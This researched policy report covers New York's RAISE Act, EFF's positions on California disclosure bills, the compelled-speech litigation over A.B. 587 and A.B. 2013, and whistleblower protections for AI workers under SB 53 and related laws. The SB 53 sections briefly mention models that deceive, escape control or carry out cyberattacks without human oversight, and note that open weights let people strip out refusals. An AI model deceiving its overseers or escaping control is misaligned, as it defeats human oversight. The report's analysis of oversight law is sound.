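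The rewrite also deleted the three-part test for harm done by other people, as Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. This makes the law's wording stricter, because another person's conduct no longer has to be a probable consequence of the developer's activities. The risk need only be "foreseeable and material", and those activities need only "materially contribute" to the harm. The change has little practical effect, though, since that risk doesn't bar a release under the final law. A developer must assess the risk, publish a summary and report the harm if it happens, and can still argue in court that someone else was responsible.

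According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul's memo approving the act allows a developer reporting an incident with a model modified by an unaffiliated party to state the limits of its own knowledge. California's business lobby had wanted a broader provision in SB 53, under which a developer's duties would not extend to such models at all. New York's final text doesn't include Hochul's assurance, but a developer could easily comply because a report need only give a date, a reason, a short description and whether the model was in internal use.

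One addition, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, could make disclosure more demanding, because it may consider further reporting or publication requirements if they would help safety and transparency. Mozilla had objected to giving officials a comparable power over SB 1047's thresholds. New York's office can't change the RAISE Act's thresholds, which are in the statute, but it could ask covered developers for much more than California does.

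The June text was due to take effect on 19 March 2026, ninety days after Hochul signed it. She signed the amendment on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Going by those dates, the release ban was in effect for about a week, though there is no sign that the state enforced it. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### After the signing

Some opponents softened their position after the bill was amended. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group that had lobbied against the bill, called the amended version's alignment with California "a positive step" towards reducing the patchwork of state rules. OpenAI and Anthropic also expressed support for the signed law, according to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. Companies that already had to comply with California's SB 53 benefited from having nearly the same rules in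 both states, whatever they thought of disclosure.

The AI Alliance, CCIA, NetChoice and the R Street Institute do not seem to have withdrawn their objections or renewed them against the final text. Hochul's rewrite addressed the Alliance's complaints about downstream liability and a de facto ban, but kept the computing threshold and the published safety plan. If the Alliance had fought the amendment in early 2026, that would have been good evidence that it opposed disclosure itself. Its apparent silence is weaker evidence that it did not, because without the amendment the stricter June law would have stood.

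The campaign against Bores continued as he ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political committee that can raise unlimited money), made him its first named target. Its backers included Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the AI company Perplexity, and it spent millions of dollars against him, according to the Tech Oversight Project. Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 to Micah Lasher, by 35% to 39% with most of the votes counted, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026). City & State (2026) called the race New York's most expensive congressional primary of the year. AI regulation was a major issue, but the result doesn't show how much the super PAC's money mattered, because Lasher also had the endorsements of Hochul and the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler.

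## When do digital-rights groups oppose disclosure duties?

EFF seems to have taken no position on SB 53 or the RAISE Act, but it has fought other disclosure requirements. In June 2026 it opposed A.B. 412, a California bill that would have made AI developers tell copyright owners whether their works were in a model's training data. Two years earlier it went to court against a law that made social-media companies report how they moderate content. Neither measure restricted the release of a model, so EFF must have opposed them for another reason.

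### The copyright bill

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced A.B. 412 in February 2025, and it stalled that summer. EFF celebrated the delay in *California A.B. 412 Stalls Out* (2025), though it called transparency in AI development "a laudable goal". When the bill returned, EFF (2026) wrote to the Senate's privacy committee on 1 June about the 28 May version. EFF said that it supported "thoughtful transparency" but that complying with this bill would be impossible.

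EFF mainly objected that developers cannot find out which works in their training data have a registered copyright. The Copyright Office offers no way to search its records automatically in bulk. Owners often register photographs and newspapers in groups, with little detail about each item, and may register a work after a developer has looked for it. In a blog post three days later, EFF added that software companies can register proprietary code without publishing it, so a developer has no code to compare with its training data.

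EFF also objected to the bill's reach. The bill counted anyone who made a generative model available to Californians as a developer, including a hobbyist who adjusted someone else's open model. The May version exempted universities and government bodies but not other non-commercial or open-source work. EFF expected large companies to hire lawyers and small developers to give up. It also argued that copyright owners could already sue and that federal copyright law might override the bill. More than 100 copyright suits against AI companies were under way, and where the training data was unclear, courts had sometimes made assumptions against the companies.

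The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) sets out the case made by the bill's sponsors, the Concept Art Association, the National Association of Voice Actors and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA. An earlier law, A.B. 2013, requires only a general summary of training data, so an artist has to file a lawsuit to find out whether a particular drawing was used. The committee thought this was out of the question for many artists because the companies are so wealthy. EFF's count of lawsuits is a weak answer because it shows only that some copyright owners can sue, which doesn't mean a freelance illustrator can. The Concept Art Association also argued that developers should welcome the duty to disclose, since they could reassure people whose work they had not used and negotiate licences with the rest.

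Bauer-Kahan's amendments of 11 June dealt with much of EFF's complaint. An owner would have to make a request and supply a registration number, so the developer would no longer need to search the Copyright Office's records. The developer would then have 30 days to search its own training data for exact or similar copies and send the owner a list. The bill now covered only models in commercial use or available for "reasonably foreseeable commercial use". An owner who got no answer could sue for $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever was greater, and each day of delay was a new violation. The text of 30 June, which GovBuddy's *AB 412* (2026) reproduces, gave developers another 30 days to correct a violation before an owner could sue.

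Complying with that version would still have been expensive, though "impossible" no longer describes it well. The search had to recognise cropped images and excerpts, but the owner did not have to supply a copy of the work in a form suitable for training, so a developer might have had little more than a registration number to search with. An open-weight model would probably have counted as available for commercial use if its licence allowed such use, even if its developer earned nothing from it.

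The committee still listed EFF as an opponent for the hearing on 23 June, although EFF's letter concerned the previous version. The list also included Creative Commons, which publishes free copyright licences, the non-profits Public Knowledge and Library Futures, the California Chamber of Commerce and the American Innovators Network. Mozilla, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and the AI Alliance were not on it. Several of the non-profits work on copyright, and EFF had complained in 2025 that the bill would produce "reading lists" for new lawsuits. The non-profits may have been defending the freedom to train on copyrighted works at least as much as they were defending small developers.

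The Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 12 votes to none, but the California Senate Appropriations Committee held it back on 13 August. Its *Senate Appropriations Hearing Results* (2026) record the decision but give no reason. The *Legislative Update* from CSAC, the state's association of counties, described bills that failed at this stage as "effectively dead".

### When disclosure is compelled speech

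The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Whether a disclosure law survives a challenge depends mostly on which of three tests a court applies:

- Under strict scrutiny, the state must have a compelling interest and must tailor the law narrowly to it. Few laws pass.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, the usual test for commercial speech, the state needs a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between that interest and the law.
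- Under the *Zauderer* test, which takes its name from a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, the state can require a seller to give uncontroversial facts about its own goods or services, as long as the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome.

California's social-media law, A.B. 587, failed the first of these. It required large platforms to report to the state how they handled six categories of content, including hate speech and disinformation. X Corp. sued, and two civil-liberties groups, EFF and FIRE, filed briefs supporting its appeal (*Brief of Amicus Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2024; *Brief of Amicus Curiae Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression*, 2024). In September 2024 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, found that X was likely to win. According to Midpage's *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court held that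 the reports on those categories were compelled non-commercial speech and that strict scrutiny applied. To report how it treats disinformation, a platform has to take some position on what disinformation is, and an official who receives the report can press the platform to remove more.

A.B. 2013, the training-data law, is less intrusive. Since 1 January 2026, it has required developers of generative AI available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets that covers twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026). In a letter opposing A.B. 412, the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) praised A.B. 2013 for balancing transparency and confidentiality.

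Five months later, xAI sued to block it. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's complaint against a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". The company argued that the law compelled speech, discriminated against its viewpoint, took its property without compensation and was too vague. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) points out, in favour of the property claim, that the law also covers models released before it existed, whose developers could not have known that they would have to disclose anything.

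Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026 because xAI had not shown that it was likely to succeed (PPC Land, *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*, 2026). He applied intermediate scrutiny, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. On appeal, the company, since renamed SpaceXAI, wants strict scrutiny, while California and its allies want the most lenient test. CAIDP expected the Ninth Circuit to rule before the end of 2026 (*Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, 2026). The court does not seem to have ruled by early December, and the law remains in force.

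Civil-liberties groups have defended A.B. 2013. Two privacy organisations, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, signed a brief for California with AI safety groups, led by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, filed its own brief. The institute's *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments need substantial leeway to require accurate, useful information about commercial products. EFF does not seem to have filed on either side.

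In November 2026 the Ninth Circuit gave a strong hint, in a climate case, of how it might treat AI laws. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a divided panel let California require large companies to report greenhouse-gas emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these were facts that mattered to investors. It found that the state probably could not make them report emissions by suppliers and customers, whom they do not control, or publish reports on their climate-related financial risk, which it called "subjective ideological assessments" (WilmerHale, *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed*, 2026). The ruling is preliminary, and a larger panel or the Supreme Court could still change it.

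A summary of a developer's own training data is much like the emissions data that companies can be made to report, which weakens xAI's position. SB 53 is harder to classify because its basic transparency report consists of plain facts, but a large developer's assessment of catastrophic risk involves prediction and judgement, and many people dispute the premises. NetChoice made a similar objection to the RAISE Act. California could answer that such an assessment concerns the danger of the developer's own product, like a warning label, whereas the climate reports concerned how a changing world might affect the company. California would also have to show that the information matters to customers or investors, since the court tied commercial speech to transactions. New York's courts are in a different circuit and would not have to follow a Ninth Circuit ruling, though they might find it persuasive.

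The court distinguished a company's own conduct from other people's, much as open-source critics did in 2024. A duty to investigate what strangers do with downloaded weights would resemble the part of the climate law that probably fails. SB 53 avoids most of that problem because developers need only report incidents they discover.

### Which duties meet opposition

| | A.B. 412, final version | A.B. 2013 | A.B. 587 | SB 53 |
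|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Commercial developers of any size, and some who give models away | Developers of any size | Large social-media companies | Developers above 10^26 operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Cost for a small developer | High: search tools, deadlines and lawsuits | Low to moderate: a written summary | None | None below the threshold |
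| Can the company know the facts? | Often, with effort | Mostly | Yes, but the categories are contested | Yes for its tests and the incidents it finds; risk is a judgement |
| Does the state learn about individual users? | No | No | No | No |
| Response of digital-rights and free-speech groups | EFF and others opposed | Several defend it in court | EFF and FIRE supported the challenge | Mostly silent; Oakland Privacy in favour |

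Coverage of small developers, cost and the difficulty of finding the facts explain the opposition to A.B. 412 fairly well. Coverage alone explains little, because several privacy groups defend A.B. 2013, which also applies to small developers. Small developers seem to need protection mainly when a duty is expensive or requires information they don't have. According to CAIDP, Anthropic and OpenAI were already working to comply with A.B. 2013, so at least well-resourced developers can produce the summaries it requires.

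These four laws don't differ in whether the state learns about users. The evidence that this factor matters to digital-rights groups comes from SB 1047. EFF attacked the bill's rules on identifying customers of computing clusters as a threat to privacy.

None of the four features explains why EFF opposed A.B. 587. The law covered only big companies, which knew their own policies, and it cost small developers nothing. The missing feature is probably that it made companies state their views on lawful but controversial speech to an official who might want them to change those views. SB 53 mostly avoids this because it covers only mass casualties, huge losses and loss of control. EFF would probably oppose an amendment that made developers report how their models handle political misinformation, even if it applied only to OpenAI and Google.

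This explanation rests on a handful of laws, and it is easy to find features that fit when we already know which laws the groups opposed. Much of the opposition also comes from EFF, so the pattern may reflect EFF's views more than those of digital-rights groups in general.

### Are open weights a form of disclosure?

Defenders of open models can argue that a developer who publishes a model's weights has already disclosed more than any report could, and so should have fewer disclosure duties. The argument has some merit, because anyone with the weights can test the model without the developer's permission, remove its refusals, measure what it can do without them and repeat the test years later. Outside testers of a closed model depend on whatever access the company sells them, and the company can change the model or close their accounts.

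But much of what disclosure laws require is not in a model's weights. The weights contain no list of training data. A model can sometimes reproduce a passage word for word, which is good evidence that the passage was in its training data, but a failure to reproduce it does not show that the passage was absent. Outsiders also cannot learn from the weights what the developer's own tests found, which warnings the developer overrode, or whether somebody stole an unreleased model.

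Outside testing of an open model also starts after release, when the developer can no longer withhold the model. The developer's own findings before release therefore matter more for an open model than for a closed one. Testing the largest open models requires expensive hardware, so only a fairly small number of laboratories can do it.

A.B. 412 sensibly exempted models trained entirely on datasets that were already available to the public free of charge, but it had no exemption for open weights. However, a developer that had trained on copyrighted books could not safely publish its dataset to escape the disclosure duty, because distributing a copyrighted work is one of the owner's exclusive rights.

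Under the same principle, an open-weight developer would still have to comply with almost all of SB 53, since the law mainly requires information about the developer's plans, tests and incidents. The case for a lighter duty is stronger for outside evaluators' access, because publishing the weights largely provides it. However, SB 53 doesn't require any developer to give that access.

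## How do whistleblower protections for AI employees work, and whom do they leave out?

Employees often know about dangers that outsiders cannot find by examining a model, but they can lose their jobs for telling the government. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, explain that no single federal law protects all whistleblowers. Government employees may report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, while federal law protects workers in private companies mainly when they report particular kinds of wrongdoing. Most state laws protect only reports of illegal acts. An engineer who reports that a model could help a terrorist make a biological weapon may therefore have no protection, because releasing such a model is usually legal.

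### Where the demand came from

In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company, risking nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, but the law had given him little help.

That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The signers objected to broad confidentiality agreements that kept them from speaking about the dangers they saw. They also argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws protect people who report illegal activity and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

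To answer both complaints, a law would have to stop companies from buying silence and also protect employees who report dangers that are still legal.

### How four laws compare

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, what those people may report and to whom, how sure they must be, and what they can win if their employer retaliates. A gap in any of these can leave an employee with no protection.

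The table compares California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code (FindLaw), with the section that SB 53 added to the same code (California Legislature). It also covers section 740 of New York's Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition* (New York State Senate), and a federal bill, the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025).

| | California, section 1102.5 | SB 53's own section | New York, section 740 | Federal bill |
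|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employers | Any | Frontier developers | Any | Any business engaged in commerce |
| Who has protection | Employees | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees and self-employed contractors, including former employees | Employees and contractors, current or former |
| What they may report | Violations of law | Specific and substantial dangers from a catastrophic risk; violations of SB 53 | Violations of law; substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety | Violations of federal law involving AI; failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger; security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI |
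| To whom | Government agencies; managers; colleagues who can investigate | The Attorney General; federal authorities; managers; covered colleagues who can investigate | Supervisors; public bodies, usually after telling the employer | Regulators; law enforcement; Congress; supervisors; colleagues who can act |
| Belief required | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable | Reasonable |
| Main remedies | Damages, legal fees, up to $10,000 for the employee | Temporary court orders and legal fees; damages not spelled out | Reinstatement, lost pay, legal fees, up to $10,000, punitive damages for wilful violations | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages, legal fees |

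All four protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, as long as her belief was reasonable. None expressly protects an employee who goes to a newspaper or posts a warning online, even if the danger is imminent.

New York's law has the widest reach of the three already in force. It used to exclude independent contractors, but amendments added contractors and former employees, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Whistleblower Protections for Employees Expand in New York*. California lets employees go straight to the government, while in New York an employee must normally try to tell a supervisor, and give the employer a reasonable chance to fix the problem, before going to a public body. She can skip this step in some cases, such as when the danger is serious and imminent or when she reasonably expects the employer to destroy evidence. New York's courts may order an employee to pay the employer's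 legal fees if her claim had no basis in law or fact.

The federal bill is broader than SB 53, but it protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger, whereas Sayidali and colleagues describe it as protecting employees who disclose such a danger. If an employee discovers a danger and immediately tells a regulator, her employer might argue that it had not yet failed to respond. Courts could read the clause generously, but an employee deciding whether to speak would be safer if the bill explicitly protected reports of the danger itself.

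### The RAISE Act's missing clause

New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower protections of its own. Accounts differ on this, probably because an early draft did include some. The bill that Alex Bores introduced in March 2025, published by the New York State Senate, had a section on employees' rights, which Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025) correctly reported that May. The section was gone from the Senate's text by June, when the legislature passed the bill. The replacement text in the Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) did not restore it, and the section list in the Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has no entry for employees.

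The final RAISE Act leaves rights under other laws intact, so section 740 still protects AI workers in New York. From January 2027, that protection will also cover reports of RAISE Act violations.

The deleted section would have protected a few people whom section 740 leaves out, such as unpaid advisers on catastrophic risk and contractors who employ their own staff. It would also have let people report to the state's Attorney General without telling the developer first. But it covered only risks of at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, whereas section 740 sets no minimum. Most employees therefore lost little when it was deleted, which supports Bores's explanation that existing labour law already covered much of the same conduct.

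### SB 53's two levels of protection

Section 1102.5 protects any employee of a frontier developer who reports a violation of SB 53. The section covers violations of any state statute, and SB 53 expressly preserves it. The Institute for Law & AI points out that employees can therefore tell officials when a company has misled the public about catastrophic risk, broken its own safety framework or failed to report an incident.

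Disclosure duties and whistleblower protection reinforce each other. Each duty adds a kind of violation that employees can safely report, and the more a company promises in its framework, the more its staff can report if it breaks those promises. Protecting whistleblowers also helps the state, because officials have few other ways to learn that a published safety report is false.

Only "covered employees", those whose work concerns the risk of critical safety incidents, are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that breaks no law. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition might include everyone who works on information security, because the whistleblower chapter counts the theft of model weights as a critical safety incident even if it damages only property. On a narrower reading, the definition might include only the team that studies catastrophic risk. Before reporting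 such a risk, an employee outside that team has to guess which reading a court would choose.

An employee who is unsure whether she is covered may be able to tell from the developer's notices. The developer must either post a notice of whistleblower rights in the workplace or send a written notice to each covered employee every year. If it sends written notices, receiving one is good evidence that the company considers her covered. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* tells employers to notify all employees, but the statute requires notice only to covered ones.

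Covered employees may also be safer when their evidence includes trade secrets. Section 1102.5 does not stop an employer from acting against an employee who breaches the confidentiality of trade secrets, but SB 53's own section has no such exception. Test results and details of a model's training can be trade secrets, so this difference could matter to an ordinary employee who wants to prove that a safety report is false.

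Large frontier developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. They must update the employee monthly on the investigation and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter, leaving out any officer or director whom the report accuses. The Institute for Law & AI found that an employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. SB 53 doesn't forbid companies from trying to identify her, and a company that succeeds could punish her for a sincere but poorly founded report.

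The whistleblower chapter applies to all of a frontier developer's foundation models, so a covered employee could warn the Attorney General about an open-weight model too small to require a transparency report.

In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, a commentary on an early draft, the AI Whistleblower Initiative asked what would happen if a Meta employee noticed that someone had modified the company's Llama model to cause catastrophic harm. Under the enacted text, a covered employee at a frontier developer could report the danger if she reasonably believed that the company's release of the model had materially contributed to it. Her report would not make the company responsible for what that person did or require it to recall anything.

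### Must somebody be hurt first?

Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that concerns "should not need to result in these dramatic occurrences to be worthy of whistleblowing". Luskin is referring to SB 53's critical safety incidents, most of which require death, injury or other harm. If employees could speak only after such an incident, the law would provide almost no advance warning.

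The statute, however, lets covered employees report a danger resulting from a catastrophic risk, and such a risk can exist before anyone is hurt. The Institute for Law & AI likewise concludes that employees can come forward before their concerns turn into concrete harm. The definition of a critical safety incident helps determine who is covered, since covered employees are those who work on the *risk* of such incidents. Luskin's list of incidents also omits deception by a model, which can qualify without injury or damage.

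Her criticism fits other employees better. They may report violations of SB 53, including a failure to report an incident, but apart from deception, there is usually no incident to report until harm has occurred. They can still report before any harm occurs if the company has misled the public or failed to follow its framework.

An employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that a risk exists. Luskin is right that a good-faith belief alone is not enough, but she overstates the standard when she writes that whistleblowers would have to show that the risk is foreseeable and material.

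### Who and what SB 53 leaves out

Contractors are the most important group without protection. Frontier companies often use them to evaluate models and for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Lawmakers removed them from SB 53's whistleblower protections before passing the bill, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), an analysis for the Assembly floor. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one company over a long period might persuade a court that she is an employee. Workers from a staffing agency may have a better claim, because section 1102.5 also applies to some companies that use another employer's workers. An independent evaluator with several clients probably couldn't make either argument.

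Family members have some protection, though the institute also counts them among those left out. This matters in the Bay Area, where both members of a couple often work in AI. Section 1102.5 forbids an employer to punish an employee because a relative made a report that the section protects. It doesn't cover an employee whose relative reported a danger that broke no law, since only SB 53's own section protects that report.

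SB 53 also doesn't mention former employees. It bars frontier developers from using a contract to stop a covered employee from reporting a catastrophic risk to the Attorney General. But a developer may still be able to make a departing employee promise not to criticise it in public, a promise Kokotajlo refused to make. The federal bill covers former employees and would not let anyone sign away its protections. The AI Whistleblower Initiative wants the bill to also forbid companies from using confidentiality or non-disparagement agreements to discourage reports, as a securities regulation already does. The Initiative also wants protection for public warnings when other channels have failed or the danger is serious and imminent.

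SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is far higher than those in other whistleblower laws. The Institute for Law & AI calls the casualty threshold unprecedented and notes that New York protects reports of significant harm to a single person. A threshold makes sense for deciding which companies must write safety reports, because those reports cost money. It is harder to justify for whistleblowers, since a company can comply simply by not punishing them. A lower threshold would probably not flood officials with minor complaints, because the AI Whistleblower Initiative estimated that only hundreds or low thousands of people would be in a position to report.

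All the casualties or damage must also come from a single incident of a listed kind. If a model contributed to hundreds of deaths in different places and at different times, those deaths might not count together. The list also excludes some very large disasters, such as the AI Whistleblower Initiative's example of a model mismanaging an electricity grid. That failure would probably not count under the enacted law if the model neither committed a crime nor escaped control.

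A similar gap affects open-weight models. SB 53 covers cyberattacks by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, but not attacks in which a hacker directs the model at each step. Many worries about open-weight models concern deliberate misuse by people. The catastrophic-risk rule would therefore not protect an employee who foresaw a human-directed attack on hospitals, even if she expected it to kill hundreds.

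### Proving retaliation and paying for it

An employer that wants to punish a whistleblower can usually cite another reason. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of misconduct, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody outside the company could establish whether the dismissal was retaliation.

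SB 53 makes retaliation cases easier for a covered employee to win. She must show that her report was more likely than not a contributing factor in her punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025) notes that California's Supreme Court confirmed in 2022 that a separate section of the Labor Code governs how courts evaluate claims under section 1102.5. The Institute for Law & AI lists the same reversal of the burden of proof among the remedies open to ordinary employees. A covered employee can also seek a temporary court order against retaliation, which stays in force during an appeal.

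The statutory penalty for retaliation is small. Section 1102.5 allows up to $10,000 per employee for each violation, at most 0.002% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million do not apply to retaliation, but Greenberg Traurig's summary mentions the two together, which could lead employers to think they do.

A covered employee who reported a danger that broke no law may not be able to get even the $10,000, because the penalty applies to violations of section 1102.5, which protects only reports of illegal acts. The AI Whistleblower Initiative asked for clarification of this point in the early draft, but the enacted text does not clarify it.

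A lawsuit is probably a stronger deterrent, since losing a job can cost an AI researcher a large salary and equity. Greenberg Traurig expects that covered employees can claim damages. Luskin is less confident because SB 53 doesn't specify back pay or compensation, and she expects litigation over this.

A protected report may also achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that California's Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. From January 2027, the Attorney General must publish an anonymised annual summary of covered employees' reports.

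### A danger of 30 deaths

Suppose a safety engineer and a self-employed contractor test the same model for a large frontier developer. Each reasonably believes the model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that would kill 30 people and seriously injure a few others. The company has broken no law. Both warn the state's Attorney General, and the company fires them both.

| Law | Safety engineer | Contractor |
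|---|---|---|
| California, section 1102.5 | No protection, as she reported nothing illegal | No protection, for the same reason and because he is not an employee |
| SB 53's own section | No protection if 30 deaths is the worst she foresees | No protection, as he is not an employee |
| New York, section 740 | Protection, if she told a supervisor first or an exception applied | The same, unless he employs other people |
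| Federal bill | Protection, if she reasonably believed the company had failed to respond to the danger | The same |

Small differences in the facts could change the engineer's position under SB 53. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, so 21 serious injuries in the same attack would bring the total to 51 and cross the threshold. She can also report if her best estimate is 30 casualties but she reasonably sees a material risk of 60, because she doesn't need to think that more than 50 are likely. The threshold is therefore easier to meet than it first appears, though an engineer without a lawyer might not realise that.

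The company's safety framework could also help her. If it promised safeguards for any model that gives meaningful help with chemical weapons, and the company released this model without them, she could report the broken promise regardless of how many deaths she expected. The contractor would not have this option under California law.

California's courts also recognise claims for wrongful dismissal in violation of public policy. Luskin thinks these claims give AI employees significant rights that don't depend on SB 53's thresholds. But the engineer would have to connect her dismissal to a policy established by a statute or constitution, which is harder when no law forbids what the company did.

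New York's law protects both of them in this case, but OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco, so many of the people who test the most capable models depend on California's narrower rules.

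## Who supports whistleblower protection, and who resists it?

Open-source critics should find whistleblower protection easier to accept than anything else in these bills, because it sets no conditions on releasing a model and doesn't require developers to control the people who use it. It can also help people who care little about catastrophe, because employees may discover fraud, illegal surveillance or biased hiring software as well as dangerous models.

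How much whistleblower protection helps depends on how broadly lawmakers write the clause. SB 53's whistleblower section covers only catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53, so an engineer who finds that her company's software discriminates illegally has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also protect her if the discrimination broke federal law.

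### Support for the early draft

In April 2025, when SB 53 contained only its whistleblower clause and the plan for CalCompute, its three sponsors made much the same case as *A Right to Warn*. They also argued, in a passage quoted by the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025), that hazards in older industries are likely to break some existing law, whereas AI was nearly unregulated.

The sponsors presented the anonymous internal channel as an emerging norm, since OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes for raising concerns. If so, the requirement would change little for those companies, though it would stop them from abandoning the practice later. The committee's additional reason was that most government bodies lack the expertise to evaluate these models without help from insiders.

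Oakland Privacy and The Signals Network, a non-profit that represents whistleblowers in technology cases, supported an early draft of SB 53. Tracy Rosenberg, Oakland Privacy's advocacy director, told the San Francisco Public Press that her group wanted the protections to be "fairly broad and fairly standard". Oakland Privacy therefore had a reason to back the bill besides the fact that it left out SB 1047's rules on identifying customers.

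### The bargaining of September 2025

Amendments made between 2 and 5 September narrowed the bill's whistleblower protections. According to the San Francisco Public Press, earlier drafts had protected any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer, but the new text protected only employees whose work concerned the risk of critical safety incidents. The newspaper notes that Newsom's working group had recommended protecting contractors, who often outnumber employees in the AI industry.

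The amendments also excluded risks arising from "lawful activity of the federal government". Two months earlier, the Defense Department had announced partnerships with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Someone who feared an accident with a military AI system would now have to guess whether a court would consider the activity behind it lawful.

Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network called the smaller number of people protected "concerning" and said it threatened transparency and accountability. Rosenberg said SB 53 was "nowhere near good enough" if it was the only AI safety law California would ever pass.

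Rosenberg objected to the limits on who could report and on what they could report. Her first objection is stronger, because lawmakers made the group of protected people much smaller after April, whereas the draft that Oakland Privacy supported that month already confined the clause to catastrophes. That draft required a risk of more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The enacted law lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50 but makes other parts of the definition stricter. For example, the April draft covered any cyberattack on the required scale, while the final law covers only those that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

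She also exaggerated when she said an employee would need "a crystal ball" to show how much damage a risk would cause, since reasonable cause is enough. The newspaper's comparison of whistleblower laws likewise exaggerates by listing SB 53 as giving no protection before harm occurs.

Despite their disappointment, neither group seems to have withdrawn its support. For its hearing on 11 September, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed both as supporters, along with California's labour federation and the state branch of the service workers' union SEIU. The list may predate the two groups' reaction to the amendments, so it is weak evidence that they accepted the new clause.

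A letter of 24 September is better evidence that the broader coalition could accept the narrowing. Nearly three weeks after the bill was narrowed, Encode (2025) and 22 other organisations, many of them concerned with children, young people or privacy, urged Newsom to support it. They argued that Frances Haugen and Arturo Béjar, who exposed harms to young people at Facebook, could have come forward years earlier if such protections had existed.

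The enacted clause would not have covered that example even if SB 53 had applied to social media. When a danger breaks no law, the clause protects reports of it only if it could cause a catastrophe in a single incident, and the harm to teenagers was gradual. The signers also wrote that the bill protected "employees" who reported catastrophic risks, without mentioning that only some employees now qualified. They may have cared more about the principle, or about the bill's disclosure duties, than about the details of this clause.

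### Encode's explanation

Sunny Gandhi, vice president of political affairs at Encode, a sponsor of the bill, has given the clearest account of why its whistleblower protections were narrowed. He told the San Francisco Public Press that AI companies had pressed Wiener's team to consider the harm insiders could do by revealing proprietary information. He argued that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against their employers. He said Encode wanted to protect the public but also took seriously the companies' worries about trade secrets and being "dragged in public or in private".

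The worry about trade secrets had some basis, because SB 53's whistleblower section lacks the trade-secret exception in California's general whistleblower law. Protecting more people could therefore have led to more disclosures of confidential material, but lawmakers could have added a trade-secret exception for contractors instead of leaving them out. The worry about publicity is less convincing, because the law does not protect leaks to newspapers and exempts whistleblower reports to the Attorney General from public-records requests.

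Nobody has established who wrote the change. Wiener said he could not recall the details of the late amendments, and his spokesperson later declined to name the people and organisations involved. The Senate Rules Committee provided the newspaper with letters that companies and groups had sent to other committees, but no direct correspondence with Wiener or his staff.

Wiener's office acknowledged talks with TechNet, a trade group representing AI companies, and "technical assistance" from Anthropic. This doesn't show that either asked for this amendment. But Gandhi had little reason to invent pressure from companies, since the claim made his own side's compromise look worse. On 10 November, Wiener said he had no plans to update the law.

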